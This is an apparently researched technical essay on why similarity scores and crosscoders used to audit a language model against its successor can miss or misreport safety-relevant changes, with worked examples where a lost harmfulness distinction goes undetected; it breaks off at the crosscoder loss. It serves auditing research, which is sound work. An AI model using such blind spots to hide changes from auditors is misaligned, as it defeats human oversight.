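# Hidden invariance assumptions in tools that compare a model with its successor

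## What a comparison of two models ignores

AI developers often replace their language models. The successor may be a later checkpoint from the same training run, a fine-tuned version, a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, or a compressed copy. To study what changed inside, researchers run the same inputs through both models and compare the numbers that each computes along the way. Their tools range from simple similarity scores to learned dictionaries of features and small classifiers that detect harmful content. Each tool ignores some differences between the models, and its mathematics determines which ones, whether or not the user thinks about it.

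Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an update changed how a chat model represents harmful requests. The auditor runs a thousand requests through the old and new versions and compares the internal vectors with two tools. The first measures the angles between requests within each version, and these differ greatly between versions. The second fits the linear map that best carries the old vectors onto the new ones, and the fit is almost perfect. Both tools work correctly. Their results differ because the update rescaled a single coordinate, which changes the angles but is absorbed by the linear map. Neither result shows whether the update matters for safety, because that depends on what the rest of the model does with the coordinate.

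### Activations and their transformations

The vectors discussed here are activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for an input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum. If the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, each word or word-piece has a vector of 4,096 numbers at every layer.

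A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation never changes its value. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally for two models. Let R and R′ hold the models' activations on the same inputs, one row per input. A measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for every φ and φ′ in the group. It is easy to overlook that φ and φ′ can differ. This matters for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Rotating only the new model's activations preserves the cosine similarity between its vectors for two different inputs, but can change the cosine similarity between the old and new models' vectors for the same input.

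The table lists the transformations that matter for comparing models. All of them except per-coordinate scaling and sparse recoding are standard groups in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues.

| Transformation | Effect on an activation vector | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the coordinates | kept | kept |
| Rotation | turns or reflects the whole space | kept | kept |
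| Isotropic scaling | multiplies all coordinates by one positive number | multiplied by that number | kept |
| Per-coordinate scaling | multiplies each coordinate by its own non-zero number | change | change |
| Invertible linear map | any linear change that can be undone, shear included | change | change |
| Translation | adds one fixed vector to every activation | kept | change |
| Sparse recoding | none; a different set of features describes the same vector | kept | kept |

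"Rotation" here means any orthogonal change of coordinates, including reflections and permutations. The invertible linear maps include all the transformations in the rows above them. The other rows don't necessarily include those above them, since a rotation is generally not a scaling, or vice versa.

Sparse recoding differs from the other cases because it changes only the description of the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large dictionary, and each learned feature in the dictionary is called a latent. Two dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well while one has a single latent for requests about weapons and the other has separate latents for firearms and explosives. A tool that compares lists of latents will register a difference even though the model is the same.

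### The same outputs from different numbers

Let h be an activation vector, and let the next step of the model compute Wh, where W is a matrix of weights. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. This is a function-preserving transformation, which changes the model's internal coordinates and adjusts the next weights to compensate. If the step also adds a bias b, a translation preserves the output too, because replacing h by h + t and b by b − Wt gives W(h + t) + b − Wt = Wh + b.

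Suppose a toy model represents a harmless chemistry question as h1 = (1, 0) and a request for help with a poisoning as h2 = (1, 1). Its weights W = (2, 3) give these refusal scores of 2 and 5, and it refuses any request that scores above 4. The cosine between h1 and h2 is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Stretching the second coordinate tenfold with D = diag(1, 10) changes the vectors to (1, 0) and (1, 10) and the weights to (2, 0.3). The scores are still 2 and 5, but the cosine drops from 0.71 to 1/√101, about 0.10. Someone who looked only at cosines would conclude that the update had taught the model to distinguish the two requests far more sharply, although no output has changed. Rotating the original vectors by 30 degrees instead gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.37, 1.37), with weights (0.23, 3.60). This changes every coordinate but leaves the scores and the cosine the same, so a tool that compares individual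 coordinates would report a change that a tool comparing angles would not.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible map to the last hidden layer of two small trained networks, and its inverse to the classifier that follows. One network recognised handwritten digits, and the other was a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Every prediction stayed the same and the raw output scores changed by about 0.00001, but the cosine between the hidden-layer representations of pairs of inputs changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

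Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap was 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten that share s members have a Jaccard overlap of s/(20 − s), so an overlap of 0.72 means that s is about 8.4. Each input therefore kept roughly 84% of its neighbours and lost about 16% (a little more if the overlap varies much from input to input). For the digits, the paper mistakenly gives the share that changed as roughly 28%.

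The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the map stretches the space. Cain varied the condition number, the ratio between the map's largest and smallest stretch. At 1, the map is a rotation and the cosines don't change. At 20, the average cosine change on CIFAR-10 was 0.08, the Jaccard overlap fell to 0.63, and 37% of inputs had a new nearest neighbour. These results prove that cosines can change while the function stays the same, but because Cain chose the maps, they don't show how often this happens in real updates.

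Cain proposes whitening as one remedy, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Cosines computed afterwards are the same whatever invertible map was applied before. Whitening is therefore itself a choice of invariance, and a broad one. In the digits network, the variance ranged from about 0.015 in the lowest-variance direction to 36.6 in the highest, and whitening gives both directions equal weight.

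### Which changes a transformer allows

Cain concludes that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map. This is correct at a linear readout, where a matrix multiplication directly follows the activation, but most of a transformer doesn't have this structure. Cain lists residual pathways and normalisation among the study's limitations.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that, because every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it through a linear map, one could transform the whole stream by any full-rank matrix and adjust all the other matrices to match. The exception they name is normalisation. This exception matters because many current models apply RMSNorm before each layer, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With such a division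 between the toy activations and the toy weights, the refusal scores become, up to a constant, 2 for the harmless question and 5/1.41 = 3.54 for the harmful request. If we then stretch the second coordinate tenfold and compensate in the weights as before, the harmless question still scores 2, but the harmful request scores 0.50 because its vector has grown from length 1.41 to length 10.05. No fixed adjustment of the weights can undo this change to the function, because the size of the error depends on the input.

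A rotation preserves lengths, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising. The gains would break this equality because they differ from coordinate to coordinate, but one can multiply them into the next weight matrix beforehand. The stream can then be rotated in any way without changing the model's output, as long as the weights that read from and write to it are adjusted to match. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, introduced this property as computational invariance. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive number also leaves the output unchanged, because RMSNorm divides the number out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical stability.

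Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For LayerNorm models, *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) therefore allows only rotations R that leave the all-ones vector in place (R**1** = **1**). In that paper, function-preserving rotations alone change the verdicts of a retrieval test. *SliceGPT* avoids the restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which produces an RMSNorm network that accepts any rotation. Which changes leave a model's function intact therefore depends on whether one means the model as shipped or an equivalent rewrite of it.

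Inside a feed-forward block, each neuron applies a fixed curve to its own input, so a rotation that mixes neurons would change the result, but reordering them would not. With the ReLU curve, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the result unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) tabulate these cases by component in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For GELU, a smoother curve, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allow only reordering in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Llama-style models multiply two branches together, one with a curve (the gate) and one without. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the branch without the curve still allows rescaling, neuron by neuron, as long as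 the gate stays fixed.

Attention heads allow the most freedom to change a model's weights without changing its output. A head computes how much one token draws on another from the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, then passes a mix of value vectors through an output matrix. The result depends only on the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices, so an invertible change of basis in one matrix of a pair can be cancelled by its inverse in the other. Rotary position encoding, which Llama-style models use, removes much of this freedom because it puts a rotation that depends on token position between the query and key matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that the changes still possible for queries and keys are those that act separately on each pair of coordinates the encoding rotates. The encoding does not affect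 the freedom between values and outputs.

The right invariance for a comparison therefore depends on where in the model the activations come from. CCA (canonical correlation analysis) scores ignore every invertible linear map, which is too much for the residual stream but about right for the value vectors of a single attention head. CKA (centred kernel alignment) ignores only rotation and isotropic scaling. These are almost exactly the changes that can be made to the residual stream of an RMSNorm model without affecting its outputs, provided the weights are adjusted to compensate.

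### Privileged axes

All of this describes what the finished function permits. Training can still favor some angles for a model's features over others, and there is good evidence that it does.

The axes of feed-forward neurons are special by construction because the activation function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such function, but its axes turned out to be special anyway. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that reached extreme values. They tracked this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The team then rotated the weights of a trained RMSNorm model and its loss barely changed, which shows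 that the model worked equally well in any coordinates even though training had picked out particular ones.

They suspected Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, which scales the step for each weight by a running record of that weight's own gradients. To test this, Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed past 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, though SGD needed about sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is one small model, but the contrast is hard to explain if Adam isn't the cause. It also fits the finding by Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent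 Assumptions*, that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameter space.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) made two copies of a small transformer, rotated the query and key matrices of each head in one copy, and trained both on the same arithmetic data in the same order. The copies initially computed the same function. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than rounding-sized noise could explain, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. With SGD, the copies did not diverge. A rotation that leaves a frozen model's function unchanged can therefore change the result of fine-tuning it with Adam.

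The axes of separately trained models have very little in common, according to the newest measurement. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families. They paired each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another and checked the pairing on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap is small but real, since it appeared in all 12 pairs and grew during training in a separate series of checkpoints. The best rotation the team found did far better than the native axes, which they call "partially canonical". A tool that ignores rotation therefore misses a small shared component, but there is almost no basis for matching coordinate 17 of one model with coordinate 17 of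 an unrelated one.

### How the successor came about

Whether coordinates carry over from one model to another depends mostly on ancestry. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so the two share every axis at step zero, and little in a short fine-tune would rotate them. The same is true of neighbouring checkpoints from one run. Singh's averaging experiments provide indirect evidence, because averaging two models' weights works only if each coordinate plays about the same role in both. Copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2-small weights could be averaged without increasing the loss. The rotated twins that Singh trained from scratch with Adam could not, even after Procrustes alignment, which fits the rotation that best maps one model onto the other. It therefore makes sense to compare a fine-tune with its parent in raw coordinates. A direction that has rotated relative to the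 parent is a finding, and a tool that ignores rotation can discard it.

A model retrained from scratch shares no training history with its predecessor. Theus and colleagues wanted to connect independently trained GPT-2 models by a straight line through weight space without the loss rising along the way. Reordering neurons was often not enough, so they also had to match attention heads and fit a rotation of the residual stream. Without some such alignment, a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison of two separately trained models mainly measures differences in their random initializations.

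Whether a distilled model shares its teacher's internal coordinates depends on how it was initialized. Distillation trains a student to imitate the teacher's outputs, which doesn't constrain the student's internal coordinates. A student that started as a trimmed copy of the teacher still inherits the teacher's coordinates, but one that started from random weights doesn't, and may have a different number of them.

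Quantised copies are especially likely to mislead a comparison, because they look closest to the original model but may have been rotated. Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. Adam leaves outlier coordinates that widen the range those bits have to cover, so several methods rotate the model first to spread the outliers out. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the RMSNorm gains into the weights and then builds a random rotation Q into every matrix that touches the residual stream. This changes the stream's activations from X to XQ but leaves the output the same at full precision. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random. In LLaMA-2 7B, the kurtosis of many layers exceeded 200 before a rotation and was about 3 afterwards.

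In both methods, the weights that run in production are the rotated ones, so practically every coordinate differs from the parent model's. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA-2 7B's residual stream, the cosine between a vector and its randomly rotated version typically has a magnitude of only about 0.016. Plain rounding without a rotation doesn't cause such a change, so the auditor has to know which method the developer used. An auditor who has the rotation matrix Q can easily undo the rotation and isolate the effect of the rounding.

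Rotation leaves a model's outputs unchanged only in exact arithmetic, so a comparison that ignores it can miss a difference that matters once the models are quantized. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B, all of which would have given the same model at full precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by 13 points between the best and worst rotations.

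### Ignoring too little and ignoring too much

A tool raises false alarms if it ignores too few differences between models and misses real changes if it ignores too many. The standard example of a false alarm is the rotated copy, whose outputs are nearly the same as the parent's even though almost every coordinate is different. Klabunde and colleagues therefore ask that a measure be invariant to exactly those transformations under which one regards the activations as equivalent.

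The toy model shows why this is harder for an auditor than it sounds. Suppose a fine-tune shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its value and leaves the weights at (2, 3). The harmful request becomes (1, 0.1) and its refusal score drops from 5 to 2.3, below the threshold of 4, so the model now complies. If the fine-tune had also raised the weights to (2, 30), the score would still be 5 and the model would still refuse. A tool that ignores per-coordinate scaling reports no change in the activations in either case, so it misses the first update. A tool that doesn't ignore scaling flags both updates, even though the model still refuses after the second. Because the new activations are the same in both cases, the auditor can distinguish them only by checking the next layer's weights or the model's answers.

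## Choosing a similarity score for activations

The quickest way to compare a model with its successor is to reduce their activations at one layer to a single score. Let X hold the old model's activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each coordinate, and let Y hold the successor's. Some scores allow X and Y to have different numbers of columns, but corresponding rows must always come from the same input. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first, which makes every score below invariant to translation.

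In the formulas, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix M. ‖M‖* is the sum of M's singular values, the factors by which M stretches space along its principal directions.

| Score | Formula for centred X and Y | What it ignores besides translation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | ‖X − Y‖ | nothing |
| Mean cosine | average over inputs of the cosine between old and new vectors | the length of each vector |
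| Procrustes distance | smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over rotations Q; its square is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖* | rotation, and isotropic scaling if X and Y are first scaled to norm 1 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | correlation between the two models' lists of distances between inputs | rotation and isotropic scaling, if the distances are Euclidean |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | rotation and isotropic scaling |
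| CCA | average of the squared canonical correlations ρᵢ² | every invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | CCA on the largest principal components, usually those holding 99% of the variance | invertible linear maps that leave the retained components' span unchanged |
| PWCCA | weighted average of the ρᵢ | isotropic scaling, though it is 1 whenever an invertible map links X and Y |
| Linear regression | share of X's variance that the best linear map from Y predicts | every invertible linear map of Y, but only rotation and isotropic scaling of X |
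| Soft matching distance | square root of the smallest Σ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² over soft pairings P of columns | permutation |
| Soft matching correlation | highest average correlation between paired columns | permutation and positive per-coordinate scaling |

RSA comes from neuroscience, where two brains share no coordinates. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs within each model and correlates the two lists. CKA uses inner products instead of distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks. The paper starts from the fact that multiplying the two models' inner products pair by pair and adding up the results gives ‖YᵀX‖².

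CCA finds one direction in X and one in Y along which the activations correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that this makes CCA unstable when some directions vary far more than others. SVCCA addresses this by discarding the directions with the least variance, and PWCCA by giving more weight to directions that account for more of X.

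A score that ignores rotation can't show whether individual neurons kept their roles. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a score for that question. If the models are equally wide, it pairs each neuron with exactly one partner. If they aren't, it divides each neuron's weight among several partners so that every neuron in the other model receives the same total. Pairing each neuron with its best partner and allowing repeats would favour wide models. In the paper's example, two networks with a similarity of 0 to each other both score a perfect 1 against a third, wider network under that method. The same problem could easily affect a comparison between a small distilled model and a large teacher.

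### Should a score ignore every invertible linear map?

The argument for CCA is that the next linear layer can undo any invertible map, so two models that differ only by such a map should get a perfect score. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues trace this argument to the 2017 paper that introduced SVCCA.

Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections. The first is a theorem about small samples. Suppose a model has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, and no input's vector is a linear combination of the others. Some invertible map then carries these vectors exactly onto those of any other model that meets the same conditions. A score that invertible maps leave unchanged must therefore be the same for both models when each is compared with a third. The auditor at the start, who fitted a linear map on a thousand requests, would have this problem if the residual stream had 4,096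 coordinates. The map would fit practically any successor perfectly, even one with random weights. To avoid this, the auditor needs many more inputs than coordinates, or must fit the map on some inputs and score it on others.

Their second objection is that training isn't invariant to these maps. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the next layer learns in a limited number of steps. Rotating them makes no difference to plain gradient descent if the initial weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a score should be invariant to rotation and isotropic scaling, but not to all invertible linear maps. Also requiring invariance to per-coordinate scaling would make the score invariant to all of them, because every invertible linear map consists of a rotation, a per-coordinate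 scaling and another rotation.

This second objection is weaker for an auditor than for a scientist studying learning. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which does respond to rotation, as Singh's rotated twins showed. And an auditor with a finished successor wants to know what it computes now, which depends on the weights applied to the activations.

The main experiment in the 2019 paper tested whether a score could match corresponding layers. The team trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points and looked for each layer's most similar layer in every other copy. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. This result established CKA's reputation, but on transformers every score did reasonably well. CCA with squared correlations was among the best there,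 although it missed differences in scale between attention and feed-forward layers.

### Two examples with numbers

Suppose there are four prompts: long and harmful, long and harmless, short and harmful, and short and harmless. The old model represents each prompt with two coordinates. Across the four prompts, in that order, the first coordinate is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates long from short, and the second is (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates harmful from harmless.

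In example one, the successor triples the second coordinate. CCA is 1 because a linear map can undo the tripling. For CKA, the matrix YᵀX has 4 and 12 on its diagonal, XᵀX has 4 and 4, and YᵀY has 4 and 36, with zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore (16 + 144)/(√32 × √1312) = 160/204.9, or 0.78.

In example two, the old model's first coordinate is ten times larger, (10, 10, −10, −10), and the successor loses the second coordinate. XᵀX has 400 and 4 on its diagonal, while YᵀY and YᵀX have only the 400. CKA is 400²/(√(400² + 4²) × 400), or 0.99995, so an auditor relying on it would report no change. Yet the successor has identical activations for the harmful and the harmless long prompt, so no later layer that reads only these activations can treat the two differently.

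| Score | Example one: harmfulness tripled | Example two: harmfulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance, divided by ‖X‖ | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Mean cosine | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| Procrustes distance, at norm 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation | 0.56 | 0.99999 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.99995 |
| CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from the old model | 1 | 0.91 |
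| Soft matching correlation | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the scores show a smaller change in example two, where the model lost the distinction that matters, than in example one, where it kept it. SVCCA detects neither change. In example two, the length coordinate holds 99.01% of the variance, just over the usual threshold, so SVCCA drops the harmfulness coordinate before the comparison. The CCA score of 0.5 is the average of a correlation of 1 and a correlation of 0, but it depends on a convention. The usual formula divides by the number of dimensions in the smaller set of activations, so the score would be 1 if the auditor had deleted the successor's empty column.

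CKA misses the loss because it gives little weight to low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals CCA with each direction weighted by its variance in both models. In example two, harmfulness has a hundredth of the variance of length, so it counts for a ten-thousandth as much. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that Procrustes distance adds up the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds up their squares. The squared Procrustes distance in example two is about 0.01, which is some 200 times CKA's shortfall from 1 but still small enough to overlook.

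The two examples also show how to interpret a disagreement between CCA and CKA. A high CCA with a low CKA suggests that the successor kept the same information but changed its proportions. The reverse suggests a change, or merely noise, in low-variance directions. Dominant directions like the one in example two are common in practice because of Adam's outlier coordinates.

### Testing the scores against known differences

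Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged scores by whether they respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stay stable under changes that don't (specificity). To test specificity, they compared copies of the language model BERT pretrained from different random seeds. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed affected the score more than any change of layer did.

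To test sensitivity, the team deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and tracked the accuracy of a sentiment probe, which started at 80% (guessing gives 50%). They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two models trained with different random seeds. PWCCA reached this threshold with about 55% of the components deleted and the probe at 75%, Procrustes distance with about 85% deleted and the probe at 70%, and CKA with 97% deleted and the probe at 63%. This is the same effect as in the second worked example, but in a real model.

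A detection threshold based on the distance between models trained from different seeds is too high for most audits, because a fine-tune is usually much closer to its parent than that. The auditor could instead measure how far several harmless fine-tunes move from the same parent and use that distance as the threshold.

Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The test closest to an audit used 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The copies behaved alike on ordinary data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences where a word-overlap shortcut fails. The team computed distances from activations on ordinary sentences only. The rank correlation between distance and the accuracy gap was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. Activations can therefore reveal a behavioural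 difference even without inputs that trigger it, though not reliably. When the pretraining seeds also varied, no score's correlation exceeded 0.25 on two other stress tests.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, with 24 measures, 14 architectures, seven datasets and six tests. In two tests, a measure does well if it tracks differences in the models' accuracy or individual predictions. In the other four, the differences between models are known in advance, for example because some were trained on random labels or with a planted shortcut. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

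Although CKA ranked first, it has weak spots. For BERT on film reviews, it tracked differences in predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48. But it was poor at grouping models by how much they relied on the planted shortcut, which is closer to what a safety auditor wants to know. On that task, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.38, against 0.64 for three scores that compare each input's nearest neighbours.

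Preprocessing also changes what a score ignores. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale the activations to norm 1. The version without scaling scored 0.86 at separating BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, while the version with scaling scored 0.49. The activations' overall magnitude was evidently useful for this task, and the routine scaling step removed it.

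*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) introduces variants of CKA that follow random walks between similar inputs and can combine several layers. These variants set new records on ReSi's accuracy and prediction tests for language and vision, but they still ignore a rotation of any layer because they start from the same similarity matrices as ordinary CKA.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well similarity scores separate families of vision models that differ in architecture or training method. They measured separation with d′, the gap between the average within-family and between-family similarity, divided by the typical spread. Across 35 models, d′ was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching, 3.03 for Procrustes alignment and 2.02 for linear regression. The last three methods fit a mapping between models, and separation fell as the mapping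 became more flexible. Their longer study, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), added linear CKA, with a d′ of 3.91. These results are useful for determining what kind of model a successor is but of little use for judging its safety, because two members of one family can behave very differently.

### Baselines and the choice of inputs

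Even unrelated models can get high similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected CKA of two independent sets of activations grows with d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of inputs. For activations that vary equally in every direction, it is about d/(n + d), or 0.80 with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs. Real activations have a lower baseline because a few directions account for most of their variance. Scores based on shared nearest neighbours are much less affected. Their expected overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

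Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates a score further, since the maximum of many chance similarities is larger than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model many times and recomputing the score. They set anything below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match remains 1. If the auditor reports the best of many layer pairs, they have to repeat that search for each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same shuffle for all of a model's layers to keep the layers consistent.

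This correction matters most for retrained and distilled models. A fine-tuned model will almost always resemble its parent more than shuffled data would, so passing the test gives very little information about whether the update was safe.

Similar inputs can also make models look alike, because almost any network will represent two nearly identical images similarly in its first layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of two randomised image networks on 20 pictures and found a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained network and its fine-tuned version scored only 0.95. The team then subtracted the part of each model's similarity matrix that the similarity of the raw images could predict. This reversed the order, with the random pair scoring 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

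The auditor also decides which inputs to include and whether to average some of them into one row. No invariance argument covers these decisions, because they come before the score. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured their effect with speech models, where phonetics provides an independent map of how vowels should be arranged. Pretrained models reproduced this map better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Choosing a different set of five vowel categories changed this difference by 0.146 on average, although the number of categories had no measurable effect.

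Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories make weak models look better than they are. Similarly, averaging every weapons prompt into a single row in a safety audit could hide a successor's failure to distinguish a history question from a request for instructions.

The choice of score mattered less for the overall ranking in this study. RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment ordered 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. But that set included untrained networks, which are easy to place last. Among the other 16 representations, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. Someone comparing two versions of a trained model faces this harder case, because neither version is untrained.

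### When symmetric inputs change the score

CKA and RSA can also raise false alarms when the two sets of activations are not rotations of each other. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with a network of four neurons that represents a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds to the half of the circle around its preferred direction, and the four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If we turn all four preferred directions by the same angle φ, a suitably turned linear readout recovers the represented direction just as well.

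But the similarities between inputs change. For two inputs 90 degrees apart, the inner product of their activations is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 at φ = 0 and 0.5 at φ = 45 degrees. On four evenly spaced inputs, linear CKA between these two versions of the network is 0.82. That is about as low as in the first worked example, although the two networks do the same job equally well. The similarities change because turning the preferences before the ReLU is not the same as rotating the activations after it.

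The effect also appears in trained networks. The researchers trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91). A network's preferred angle had no clear relation to its reconstruction error.

With more neurons of the same tuning width, the effect shrinks quickly, but training can bring it back by silencing most neurons or making them duplicates. The rotation is also harmless only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If upright characters mean something different from sideways ones, the angle matters. In the paper's experiments, CKA also varied with rotation in three standard vision models, though the paper does not claim that the rotated representations are equivalent there. The experiments did not include language models, and it is unclear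 how often text has symmetries this exact.

### Matching the score to a safety question

To learn whether a fine-tune changed the activations at a given layer, an auditor should use the raw distance and cosine between the parent's and successor's activations on each prompt, since the two models share the same coordinates. These values also show which prompts' activations changed most.

Procrustes distance is the better choice for checking whether the prompts' activations kept their arrangement when the axes may have rotated. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so the total change over a series of updates can't exceed the sum of the individual changes. An auditor can therefore limit how far a model moves over many small updates that each look harmless.

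CKA and RSA suit questions about the dominant structure of a layer, such as whether a retrained model organises topics in the same way. A low CKA justifies a closer look, but a high CKA is no evidence that a minor feature such as harmfulness survived. The auditor can make CKA more informative by choosing prompts that differ mainly in harmfulness. In the second worked example, if all the prompts were long, centring would remove the length coordinate and leave the successor's activations with no variation, so they clearly would not match the original model's.

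CCA and linear regression, scored on held-out inputs, test whether information is still linearly available in the successor, so they suit someone who plans to train a new harmfulness probe on it. A high score doesn't show that the old probe still works, or that the model still uses the information to refuse. In the toy model from the previous section, CCA would be 1 after the update that shrank the harmfulness coordinate and made the model comply.

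Soft matching suits audits that depend on particular neurons, such as a few that earlier work linked to refusal. Its correlation version ignores reordering and positive rescaling, the changes that a ReLU feed-forward layer permits. However, it would raise a false alarm on a residual stream rotated for quantisation.

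## Finding differences with a shared sparse dictionary

A similarity score can show that a layer changed, but an auditor usually wants to know what changed, such as whether the successor has gained a new way of refusing requests or lost an old one. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once so that each latent in its dictionary can describe something in the old model, in the successor or in both. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024 and used it to list features that fine-tuning seemed to have added, but later work showed that many such features weren't new.

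### How a crosscoder works

The auditor runs the same text through both models and records the residual stream at one layer. Every token then has a pair of activations, x from the old model and y from the successor. An encoder turns the pair into a single sparse code, in which each latent j has one activation fⱼ that is zero on most tokens. Two separate decoders rebuild the pair from this code. Latent j has a decoder vector uⱼ for the old model and vⱼ for the successor, so the rebuilt activations are x̂ = Σ fⱼuⱼ and ŷ = Σ fⱼvⱼ, plus a fixed bias for each model. Training minimises this loss:

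‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

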